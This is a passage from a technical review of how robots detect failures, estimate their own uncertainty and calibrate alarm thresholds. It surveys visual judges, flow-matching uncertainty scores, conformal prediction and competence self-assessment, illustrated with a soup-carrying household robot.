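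On RoboFail, a set of real failures and successes, Guardian classified 86% of the steps correctly, against 64% for AHA. The AHA figure comes from its developers, because the model is not public. Pacaud and colleagues also connected Guardian to a robot arm that placed food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups. When Guardian reported a failure, the robot could try again, up to three times.

| Check after each step | Successes in 60 normal trials | Successes in 60 trials with a person interfering |
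|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same base model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained model confused success with failure so often that the robot performed worse in normal conditions than it did with no check.

Guardian's accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 visual judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes recognised, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63, about the same as the general model Pacaud and colleagues built it from. Guardian caught only nine of 30 failed kitchen episodes from RoboFail, but these were whole episodes and it was trained on single steps.

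The published accuracy of another detector, RoboFAC, can be misleading. It scored 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the examples were failures, so calling every example a failure would have scored about the same. In the new benchmark, RoboFAC called nearly everything a failure.

The judges' accuracy depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot. They did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, but performed close to chance when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. No model scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to answer "success". In one case it reported that an apple was clearly visible in a bowl, but the bowl was empty because the robot had dropped the apple on the way. Its reasoning was longer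 for wrong answers than for right ones, so more reasoning is not an obvious fix. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome slightly raised the best model's score, from 0.773 to 0.797.

These results don't show the best that visual judges can do. The panel left out newer large models such as GPT-6 Astra, and none of the judges received force or sound data. A soup robot would have both, and its wrist sensor can often detect contact that a camera cannot, such as whether the gripper is bearing the bowl's weight.

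Designers can also keep the large model out of the live system. In *RAFAIL* (2026), a vision-language model marks in advance which relationships between objects matter at each stage of successful demonstrations. During operation, a detector without this model tracks only those relationships, such as the one between the gripper and an object. The detector reached 73.4% balanced accuracy on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested.

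### RoboMonitor

Most of these visual monitors need someone to tell them which step the robot is on, or wait until the step is over. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, works out the current phase from the images while the robot moves. It is designed around a shortage of labelled data, because laboratories have many recordings of robots at work but few that mark when a failure began.

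Training therefore has two stages. In the first, the network learns from 25 hours of unlabelled recordings of 12 tasks. It predicts features of future images from current images and the robot's commands, infers the commands from the change between images, and fills in hidden parts of an image. In the second, it learns from 52 or 100 episodes in which people have labelled the phase, any failure and the completion of the task. This stage also penalises answers that flicker from one moment to the next. When Ajith and colleagues applied the second stage to an ordinary vision-language model, false changes of phase fell from 15.2% to 5.0%.

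In operation, RoboMonitor receives the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images, and outputs the current phase, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. Ajith and colleagues connected it to a program that selected the robot's skills and started prepared recovery actions. They tested this system in simulation on a tool-sorting task and on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a container.

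| Result | Sorting tools (simulated) | Packing reels (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failure events | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Failures detected and recovered | 11 | 13 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |

This is good evidence that a visual monitor can help a real robot finish its work, but the samples are small. Fifteen detections out of 18 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 59% to 96%, and 40 real trials without a false trigger are compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to 7%. Both results also come from tasks without a person in the way.

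On a harder set of 66 recorded episodes, failure detection was weaker than phase recognition. Ajith and colleagues measured it by average precision, which is 100% if every real failure gets a higher score than every normal moment. With 52 marked episodes, RoboMonitor reached 45.9%. Robometer, a progress tracker that learns partly by comparing successful and failed runs, reached 59.4% after the same second stage. With 100 marked episodes, RoboMonitor reached 72.0% and Robometer 67.7%. Someone would therefore have to record and mark a fair number of failures for a new household task before the monitor became useful.

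Each check takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, which is fast for a model of this size. But a running child covers about 40 cm in that time, before the robot starts to brake.

### Missing expectations and late warnings

A monitor cannot report a mismatch with an expectation it was not given. *Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Failure Interpretation and Recovery* (Snijders, 2016), a thesis on domestic robots, uses the term "phenomenon of blindness" for the way a robot's awareness of its situation reflects what its designer thought of. A trip that delivers soup but scalds a child would pass every check on load, progress and final position. A designer who anticipated this risk could add a rule that the bowl must stay at least half a metre from any person.

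A monitor that learns its expectations from examples can miss those that the data don't cover. If people recorded the successful demonstrations in an empty laboratory, the monitor will not track the distance between the bowl and the child. Language models can propose expectations that an engineer forgot. In DoReMi, one of the systems that Qin and colleagues survey, a language model writes constraints for the next skill, and a vision-language model checks them at regular intervals and stops the skill if one is broken. Code-as-Monitor turns such constraints into programs that check the camera images. Neither method guarantees that the constraints will include the one needed in a given situation.

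The larger models are too slow for some checks. On a high-end graphics processor, Guardian takes 0.68 seconds per check if it answers directly and 4.3 seconds if it reasons first. Reasoning first raised its average accuracy on completed steps from 80% to 83%. Such a model can check whether the bowl is standing safely on the table before the gripper opens, but it is too slow to detect a tilting bowl in time. Detecting the tilt requires a fast test on a simple measurement.

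Visual judges can also make the same mistakes as the policy they check. In a study by Qin and colleagues, a robot assembling toy vehicles completed 292 of 300 with an AI agent monitoring it, up from 233 without the agent. In three of the eight remaining failures, a screw was only partly driven in, but both the robot's policy and the agent had judged the step complete.

Many expectations fail only after the damage has occurred. By the time the soup robot's wrist sensor registers a loss of 1.4 N, about 140 ml of hot liquid has already left the bowl, possibly onto the child. Comparing images from before and after the carry detects the spill even later. The designer can gain time by monitoring quantities that change before the harm occurs, such as the tilt of the bowl, the sideways acceleration of the arm and the distance to the child. If the plan requires a level bowl and the wrist is tilted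 ten degrees, the monitor can raise an alarm while the soup is still in the bowl.

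## Measuring the robot's confidence and calibrating it

An alarm triggered by a tilted wrist comes only after the robot has begun to tip the bowl. An estimate of how reliable the next movement is could be available before the arm moves. Most current policies provide no such estimate, so researchers have to extract one from the network.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A robot's uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the world or in the training data. For example, a child may crawl left or right, and the people who demonstrated a task may have walked round a chair on either side. More examples would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the robot's lack of knowledge, for instance because no demonstration included a glass bowl, and more data could reduce it.

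A standard formula separates the two. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to robot policies. Imagine many versions of the network that all fit the training data about equally well. For any movement,

total variance = average variance within each version + variance between the versions' averages

The first term is noise and the second is epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two versions of the soup robot's policy choose a sideways movement. In one kitchen, each version goes 10 cm left or 10 cm right with equal probability. Each version's movement has an average of zero and a variance of 100 cm², so all the uncertainty is noise, and either way round the chair may be fine. In another kitchen, one version always goes 10 cm left and the other always goes 10 cm right. The total variance is still 100 cm², but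 all of it comes from disagreement between the versions, which means the training data do not determine what the robot should do.

This also explains how a network can be confidently wrong. Many versions of the network would have fitted the data, but the robot runs only one. That network outputs a movement for every image, but training corrects its output only on images in the dataset. On other images the versions may differ widely, and running only one doesn't reveal this. In one of Lee and Har's simulations, a robot picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate had stood during training, although the plate had moved.

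Training the network to output its own variance does not solve the problem, because it learns the variance from the same data as its predictions. *LM-X* (2026) describes such a policy and cautions that the policy's estimate neither isolates epistemic uncertainty nor certifies safety on unfamiliar inputs.

### Extracting uncertainty from a policy

Many VLAs generate movements by flow matching. The network starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in about ten steps. At each step it outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in what direction the numbers should change.

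The simplest way to measure a robot's confidence is to run its policy several times on the same image, with different random numbers each time, and compare the resulting movements. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a score computed by grouping these samples into clusters and taking the entropy, which rises as the samples spread over more clusters. But the policy's weights are the same in every run, so the score mainly reflects sampling noise. If the policy steers towards a child in every run, the score is zero, which indicates no uncertainty even though the movement is dangerous.

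To measure epistemic uncertainty, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare separately trained models. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data in a different random order. Both models then compute a velocity at the same points on the way from noise to movement:

disagreement = average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

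The variable s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so late disagreement counts far more than early disagreement. Across simulations and a real robot arm, this score detected failures with 72% balanced accuracy, 8 points more than the best alternative tested. On the real arm, the team also measured how much accuracy drops in versions that need less computation.

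| Models compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models, fewest calculations | 70% | 32 ms |
| One model and a copy with disturbed weights | 68% | 29 ms |

Disturbing the weights (the last row) avoids training a second model. Lee and Har add small random changes to some of a policy's weight matrices, keep the random start fixed and measure how much the movements vary across the original and four altered copies. They tested this in 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or objects that looked different. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one; guessing gives 0.5. Disturbing the weights averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling. On a real arm that had learned to pick up a green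 cup and then faced a black one, disturbing the weights scored 0.862 and sampling 0.803, but a novelty detector did better than both, at 0.948.

The method needs no training, but the strength of the disturbance has to be tuned. On the real arm, AUROC was 0.75 at the best strength and 0.40, worse than guessing, at three times that strength. Lee and Har chose the strength using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so a designer would still have to record some failures.

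Another way to get many versions from one model is to fit a bell curve over the weights of its last layer, centred on their trained values. The software must then carry this uncertainty through every step of the movement. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that an earlier method, BayesDiff, does this incorrectly. In a simplified case, each of T steps adds an error with standard deviation σ/T. BayesDiff calculates the variance as if the robot drew new weights at every step, so the errors partly cancel and the total is T × (σ/T)² = σ²/T. But one set of weights produces the whole movement, so the errors add up in the same direction and the correct variance is (T × σ/T)² = σ². With ten steps, BayesDiff's variance is ten times too small, and finer steps make it smaller still. In tests on three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of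 the reference variance, while the corrected method came within 0.2%.

The correction is slow. On the policy π0.5, the variant that detected failures best took 1.85 seconds per decision, and every method in the comparison took at least half a second. The disagreement score of Römer and colleagues took 1.8 seconds here because the software drew its model versions from the fitted bell curve, so computing times depend heavily on the implementation.

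*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from a single model. It compares the network's internal features with those stored from training demonstrations, whereas some other detectors disturb the features and measure how the output changes. The score is close to zero when the features are near a stored example and approaches one when they are far from all of them. Over ten simulated tasks, its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.77, against 0.75 for disagreement between two models. Over 500 starting scenes, scoring took about 0.1 seconds per scene instead of 4.7.

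These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a score can do well just by separating practised tasks from unpractised ones. A count of the training demonstrations for each task reached 0.82. A robot that has practised carrying soup still needs to tell a safe trip from a risky one, but when Keller and colleagues compared starting positions within the same task, no score had an AUROC above 0.61. Chance explains part of this weak result, since 44% of the variation in outcomes arose between repeated attempts from the same position.

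The cheapest signal comes from the process that generates the movement. If only one movement is possible, the velocity stays constant and the path from noise to movement is a straight line, as Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, show. Uncertainty bends the path, and their score measures by how much:

bend = sum of |vₜ − vₜ₋₁| / average of |vₜ|

The policy already computes these velocities, so the score requires no extra runs of the network. With a target of 10% false alarms, the score detected an average of 69% of failures across nine combinations of policy and test. The detection rate ranged from 40% in one simulation to 94% on a real two-armed robot sorting medical supplies. When someone covered that robot's left wrist camera, the alarm for the left arm went off 1.2 seconds later.

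The bend mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty, and it fails to detect when a policy is confident in the wrong movement. In one simulated kitchen, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one, and the score stayed low. The part of the network that interprets the instruction made the mistake, and the part that generates movements then carried it out with no sign of uncertainty.

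### What calibration means

A disagreement of 0.3 or a bend of 0.1 is not a probability. Before the soup robot can weigh one risk against another, someone has to relate its scores to outcomes. Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the actual frequency of success, so that about 90% of the trips with 90% confidence succeed. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester groups trips by confidence and averages the gaps:

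ECE = Σ (trips in group / all trips) × |average confidence − share of successes|

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips. On 80 of them its confidence is 95%, and 72 of these (90%) succeed. On the other 20 its confidence is 70%, but only 8 (40%) succeed.

ECE = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

A low ECE does not make confidence useful. Because 80 of the 100 trips succeed, a robot that reported 80% every time would have an ECE of zero, but that number would not help anyone decide which trips to abandon. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate trips likely to succeed from those likely to fail. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. The constant 80% scores 0.16 and the original confidences score 0.14. Correcting them to 90% and 40% lowers the score to 0.12.

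### Confidence in the whole task

Some VLAs output a probability for each movement, but it can be a poor guide to whether the task will succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves without holding anything, so it doesn't matter whether its gripper is open or closed. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random, a perfectly trained policy will assign its gripper command a probability of only 50%, even when the trip is certain to succeed. Each movement can also have a high probability when the task is likely to fail. If a trip takes 100 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any error makes the trip fail, only 37% of trips succeed.

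Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the final outcome from everything the policy has output so far. The usual training method labels every moment of a trip with its final result. If the child stands up at the last second and the soup spills, the faultless first half also counts as a failure. Temporal difference calibration, borrowed from reinforcement learning, pulls each prediction f towards the next one, and only the last prediction towards the actual outcome y:

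loss = Σ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²

If half the trips that reach a cluttered doorway succeed, the prediction at the doorway settles near 0.5. Training then pulls the prediction made one step earlier towards 0.5 as well, which is a steadier target than the 0 or 1 of a single trip.

The table shows Brier scores for the OpenVLA policy on tasks that were not in the predictor's training data. All three methods use only the policy's movement probabilities.

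| Source of confidence | Simulated household tasks | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement probability | 0.364 | 0.282 |
| Predictor trained on final outcomes | 0.206 | 0.344 |
| Predictor trained by temporal difference | 0.197 | 0.192 |

However, with the internal features of another policy as input, the new method worsened one predictor's Brier score on unseen tasks from 0.148 to 0.163. The method also requires recordings of failed trips, and its confidence refers only to the outcome recorded in the labels.

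### Deriving the conformal threshold

The robot still needs a threshold at which to act. Conformal prediction sets one from past cases without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the soup robot has completed 99 successful trips, and the designer permits false alarms on 10% of such trips. As with the per-run threshold for the bowl's weight, the designer uses the highest score of each trip, then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The reasoning is as follows:

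1. The next successful trip adds one more score, which makes 100.
2. If that trip resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The new score exceeds the threshold only if at least 90 of the old scores lie below it, so its rank must be 91 or higher.
4. Ten of the 100 ranks meet this condition, so the probability of a false alarm is 10%.

For n calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

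k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Small calibration sets limit the choice of threshold. Lee and Har calibrated their real arm on 20 successful runs with α = 5%, which makes k = 20, so the threshold is the highest score they recorded. Rao and colleagues had eight calibration runs on their real robot, too few for a 10% guarantee because the formula would require the ninth smallest score.

The second step makes the central assumption that the 100 trips were equally likely to occur in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability. The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 trips that the designer might have recorded. For any one set, the long-run false alarm rate typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

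### No limit on missed failures

The derivation doesn't involve failed trips, so the guarantee holds even if the robot misses all of them. This can happen when the policy is confidently wrong, because failed trips can then score as low as successful ones. Even a monitor that draws a random number on each trip satisfies the guarantee. Calibrated the same way, it raises an alarm on 10% of successful trips and 10% of failed ones, so it misses 90% of failures.

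Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, recorded 3,180 runs and marked when each failure began. They then tested alarm thresholds and kept those that, with high probability, hold false alarms below one limit and the share of failures detected before they begin above another. If no threshold passes, the monitor is not good enough for those limits. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every repetition of the experiment in which a threshold had passed, compared with 57% to 71% for other detectors.

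### A new home, dimmer light or a different user

Suppose the 99 trips took place in one kitchen by daylight, with the same parent giving the instructions. Moving the robot to another home breaks the assumption behind the threshold. Scores may rise on trips that would have gone well, pushing the false alarm rate above 10%. Or the policy may fail more often while its scores stay low, so the robot misses more failures.

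In simulation, Keller and colleagues found that mild noise in the camera images raised the score of one of their detectors without lowering the policy's success rate. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate from 79% to 27% when synonyms replaced the names of objects, and to 13% after a thorough paraphrase. Their best detector almost always separated the reworded instructions from the originals, but dimming the light to 40% was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.84. A person who calls an object by a different name could therefore cause the robot more trouble than a broken lamp would.

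Some designers keep the old threshold in a new setting and hope it still works. When Lee and Har did this in simulation, balanced accuracy ranged from 61% to 91% depending on what had changed. They used one constant threshold for the whole run because a robot may work faster or slower in a new setting, and a threshold that varies with time would then compare different stages of the task. Rao and colleagues also avoid time-varying thresholds, because successful runs end early while failed ones continue for longer, which leaves no calibration data for the late stages.

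Setting both limits at once helps but does not restore the guarantee. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors.

Keller and colleagues also attach a separate detector to each camera and to the instruction, which can show which input has changed. They suggest that a robot could then ask someone to check the camera or rephrase the request, but they have not tested this.

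Recalibrating in the new home is the most direct remedy. At two successful trips a day, collecting 99 of them takes about seven weeks. Nine trips are enough for a 10% limit and take less than five days. However, the threshold is then the highest of the nine scores, so one odd trip could set it too high to catch most failures.

Further training can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Römer and colleagues used their disagreement score to choose which demonstrations to collect for three real tasks. After 150 demonstrations, the policy averaged 47% success, compared with 39% for the next best selection method. Each round of training changes the network's scores, so the designer has to recalibrate the threshold.

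## Recognising situations outside the robot's competence

A calibrated threshold is reliable only in conditions like those of the calibration trips, so the robot also needs to recognise when it is outside those conditions. Its competence is the set of tasks and conditions in which it succeeds reliably. Software can look for the limits of that competence by checking whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the robot usually succeeds at such a task, and whether anything has changed since the last assessment, though these checks often give different results.

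| Situation on the soup trip | Unlike the training images? | Does the robot usually succeed? | Changed since the trip began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freshly mopped floor in the usual kitchen | Hardly | No | No |
| Shallow plate that the robot has often spilled | No | No | No |
| Child walks in front of the robot halfway | No | Depends on the space left | Yes |

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained on. Robots can often complete their tasks despite such inputs. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran the OpenVLA policy on ten simulated tasks after changing the camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, instruction, layout or starting position of the robot. The policy succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs, so a robot that refused every unfamiliar scene would have needlessly abandoned more than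 half of them.

Robots can also fail in familiar scenes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a version of OpenVLA on simulated tasks that its developers had fine-tuned it for. It failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images, and in 83 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

### Measuring novelty

Novelty detectors usually compare features rather than raw images, because a slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image in one of its layers, and images with similar content tend to have similar features. These numbers place each image at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the training images form a cloud.

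One simple score, similar to the one Keller and colleagues use, is the distance from the current image to the nearest stored training image. Zhu and colleagues tried this with 450 stored points and got an AUROC of 0.82 for separating altered starting scenes from normal ones. The method needs no examples of altered scenes, but it weights all directions in the feature space equally.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much the training data vary in each direction:

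d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x stands for the features of the current image and μ for their average over the training data. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the features vary and which vary together. Suppose the soup robot had only two features, unrelated to each other. In the training data, one follows the daylight and has a standard deviation of 6, and the other follows the shape of the bowl and has a standard deviation of 2. A shift of 6 units from the average in the daylight feature gives d² = (6/6)² = 1, which is ordinary. The same shift in the bowl feature gives d² = (6/2)² = 9.

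If the training data form a bell-shaped cloud, their density at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−d²/2), so distance and density rank inputs in the same order. At d² = 9, the data are 90 times sparser than at the centre. Real data can form several clumps with gaps between them, so some detectors use a separate network trained to estimate the density.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance to flow-matching VLAs. The random starting noise changes the features even when the image stays the same, so the detector always uses the same noise. It computes a separate distance for each future action in the chunk and reports the largest. It needs the training data but no recordings of failures.

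The team tested the novelty score on real robot arms, using a measure that equals 1 if every failed run scores higher than every successful one. The result was 1.00 for the policy X-VLA on a kitchen task. For π0.5 on a task with blocks, it was only 0.73, while a check on whether successive planned movements agreed reached 0.95. Some failures evidently begin in states that the novelty score does not rate as unusual.

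### Novelty that matters to the task

A general-purpose image feature network responds to the pattern on a tablecloth as readily as to a crack in a bowl, so detectors can be good at finding changes but poor at finding dangerous ones. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, 77.5% of runs with a new camera angle failed, compared with 27.5% of runs with a new layout. But every kind of change produced both successes and failures on every task. Forecasting failure from the predicted kind of change alone gave an AUROC of 0.67.

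The main detector learned from examples of all seven kinds of change, whereas a robot in a home will meet kinds it was not trained on. The detector separated altered scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but it still passed 216 of the altered runs as normal, and 45 of those failed. It caught only 18 of 200 altered instructions when given the image alone, but 170 when given the text as well. It ran only once, before the robot moved, so it could not detect later changes, such as a toy landing on the floor halfway through the run.

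Some researchers look for signs of novelty that are tied to the task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) estimates progress from a policy's internal features. In unfamiliar states the policy can no longer advance the task, and the estimate stalls. This signal separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on tasks used to train the detectors and 0.85 on others. A new tablecloth should not trigger it while a robot serving soup is still making progress, but the robot can only detect a problem after progress has stalled, which takes time.

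*Adapting by Analogy* (2025) instead relies on a human expert. When an image is too unlike the training images, the expert describes which parts of the new scene play the same role as parts of familiar scenes. The software then retrieves behaviour from the best-matching training scenes. For the soup robot, the expert might explain that a cork mat now marks the place where the blue one used to be.

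Separating the sources of trouble can also help. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes unfamiliar images, ambiguous instructions and instructions that do not fit the scene, such as a request for soup when there is none in sight. Its software then selects whether the robot acts, reasons further or declines. The robot reasons further about partly unfamiliar cases, so it need not decline all of them.

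### Estimating the chance of success

Proficiency self-assessment means estimating how likely the robot is to complete a task with its own sensors, software and body in the present surroundings. Much of this work predates VLAs and concerns robots whose designers could list what their software took for granted. In assumption-alignment tracking, the method of *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking*, designers write a checker for each such assumption, for instance that the wheels turn as commanded. The checkers' results at any moment form a list of numbers, which the software compares with lists from earlier trips. Those trips supply a factor by which violated assumptions tend to slow the robot down:

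predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × slowdown

Suppose the soup robot has been moving for 10 seconds, plans another 20 and has a limit of 45. It will be on time if the slowdown is at most 1.75. If that was true of 12 of the 15 most similar past moments, the chance of success is about 80%. (The actual method gives closer moments more weight.)

This estimate can be wrong too. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, therefore added a second model, which predicts whether the first model's forecast of success or failure is correct. It uses four features:

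- the average distance to the most similar past moments, which is a measure of novelty
- the probability that the first model gives to its own forecast
- the cost so far, such as time, divided by the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

They tested it on a simulated robot that drove to its charger, sometimes with a distorted camera image or faulty steering, and on a real Sawyer arm that arranged nine blocks, sometimes with a failing camera. ECE is the expected calibration error, and lower values are better.

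| Model | Driving: AUROC | Driving: ECE | Blocks: AUROC | Blocks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First model, standard (Platt) calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Cao and colleagues present the last row as an improvement in both respects, but the AUROC figures measure different things. For the first model, they measure how well it separates successes from failures, and for the second, how well it separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The 0.948 therefore means that the software could usually identify unreliable forecasts, not that the arm became that good at predicting its own failures. Identifying unreliable forecasts is useful if the robot then acts cautiously.

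Novelty alone was a weak predictor. With distance as its only feature, the second model had an AUROC of 0.61 for driving and 0.63 for the blocks, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best single feature was the share of the task completed, at 0.69 and 0.75. That is a problem for the soup robot, which most needs a reliable forecast early in the task, at the stove, while it can still leave the bowl there.

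### Reassessing when something changes

A robot's forecast of how well it will do a task can go out of date during the task, for example as it moves from the stove to a child. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, first studied forecasts made only before a task began. Their robot simulated each task 100 times, compared the good outcomes with the bad and reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". In an online study, 155 people supervised simulated robots on a grid with hidden craters. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort.

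Significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater with these reports than without them. People also aborted more often, so some of the avoided failures may be tasks that nobody completed. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a failure could hurt someone, such as when the robot is carrying hot soup. Trust in the robot rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the same researchers (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) then dealt with changes during the task. Repeating the simulations every second would take too much computation, so the robot repeats them only when its observations depart from its predictions. It measures this departure with the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one, so a lower value means a bigger surprise.

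Suppose the soup robot's model predicts that it will have covered 3.0 m after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If it has covered 2.7 m, the index is 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so the robot takes no action. If it has covered only 2.5 m, the index is 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the robot simulates the rest of the trip again from its current position, including any obstacle it has detected in the meantime.

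The quick check took 0.003 seconds and the full reassessment about 46 seconds. Raising the threshold made the robot's estimates more accurate but took up more of its time. The trigger was also coarse, because the simulations kept the predicted spread in position at 1 m or more. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot reassessed only when it was at least 1.6 m from its predicted position. A soup robot would need a finer trigger and would have to stand still, well away from the child, during the 46-second reassessment.

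On a real wheeled robot, unexpected sandbags or a box in the way lowered the index, as intended. The test with a person was a demonstration, not a user study. In ten live runs, the first author supervised the robot while a box blocked its path. The robot's reported confidence fell to "very bad", the author steered it round the box, and confidence returned to "very good". This shows that the parts work together, but a parent who did not help write the software may not know what its reports mean.

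Conlon's *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a live robot that updated its forecasts, but gives no results. A six-person crew used a self-assessing robot at a simulated Mars base in the Utah desert. The robot completed every survey they requested, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024), but the article does not give how many of its forecasts were correct.

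### Maps of competence

A robot that works in the same building every day can also remember where it does well. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, start with a robot that has no such memory. For each camera image, the software finds the most similar remembered place in feature space, at a distance D, and computes

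P(known) = exp(−D²/S²)

The team used a public collection of photographs of places to set the constant S so that a photograph's nearest neighbour, such as a park for a forest, scores 0.5 on average. A place at half the typical nearest-neighbour distance scores 0.84, and one at twice that distance scores 0.06. If the nearest remembered place scores too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in the current place and stores the answer. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the remembered place.

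The team tested this on recorded images from a robot whose task was to find people in an office building. The person confirmed that the robot was competent in the first corridor, and it did not need to ask again in the other corridors. In a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid people from view, the person judged the robot incompetent. On a second pass, the robot asked no questions. A variant starts with general statements, such as "the robot is not competent in nature", and uses the similarity of words and images to extend them to parks and forests.

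This is a single route, with no error rate. The features describe the type of place, so a kitchen would probably count as known and safe even if its floor was wet. The stored answers also depend on whether the person was thinking of safety or only of the task.

Introspective perception makes finer maps, without a person's answers. A second network learns where the robot's own vision tends to err. Engineers can train it by temporarily adding a more accurate sensor, such as a laser scanner, and marking the parts of each image where the camera software disagreed with it. Afterwards the network predicts such errors from the image alone. A planner can then add them to the cost of a route:

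cost = travel time + w × probability of missing an obstacle

Suppose the soup robot can go past a glass door in 12 seconds, with a 10% chance that its camera misses an obstacle, or through the hall in 20 seconds, with a 1% chance. The hall takes 8 seconds longer but lowers the chance of a miss by 0.09. The robot therefore takes the hall if w, the delay the designer would accept to avoid one missed obstacle, exceeds 8/0.09, or about 89 seconds. If a child lives in the house, w should be far higher. AMRL's *Introspective Autonomy*, a project page from a robotics lab at the University of Texas at Austin, goes further and proposes robots that choose actions to reduce their own uncertainty.

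Such maps suit weaknesses that stay in one place, like glass or a dim corner. The network can learn only the errors that the extra sensor revealed. A laser beam may also pass through a glass door, and then neither sensor marks the door as a problem.

### When the robot lacks the concept

An unknown object is not the hardest case. A robot that has never encountered a baby walker may still find that its image lies far from all the training images, and slow down without identifying it. The wet floor is harder. Suppose the vision network computes the same features for a wet floor as for a dry one:

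f(wet floor) = f(dry floor)

Any score g that the software computes from those features is then the same for both, whether it measures distance, density or the chance of success. Better calibration cannot help, because the network has already discarded the difference. Large models trained on images and text from the web are more likely to represent a wet floor than the small networks of 2020 were, but the part that generates movements may not use that information.

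A robot can overestimate its competence in situations missing from its training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a language-model planner sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up the table. The networks that estimate each skill's value had no training examples of such skills and sometimes overestimated their value, so the robot selected them. The remedy was to reject a skill when the estimates from several such networks differed too much. The threshold came from examples of valid and invalid requests, but engineers cannot write examples in advance for hazards that nobody has thought of.

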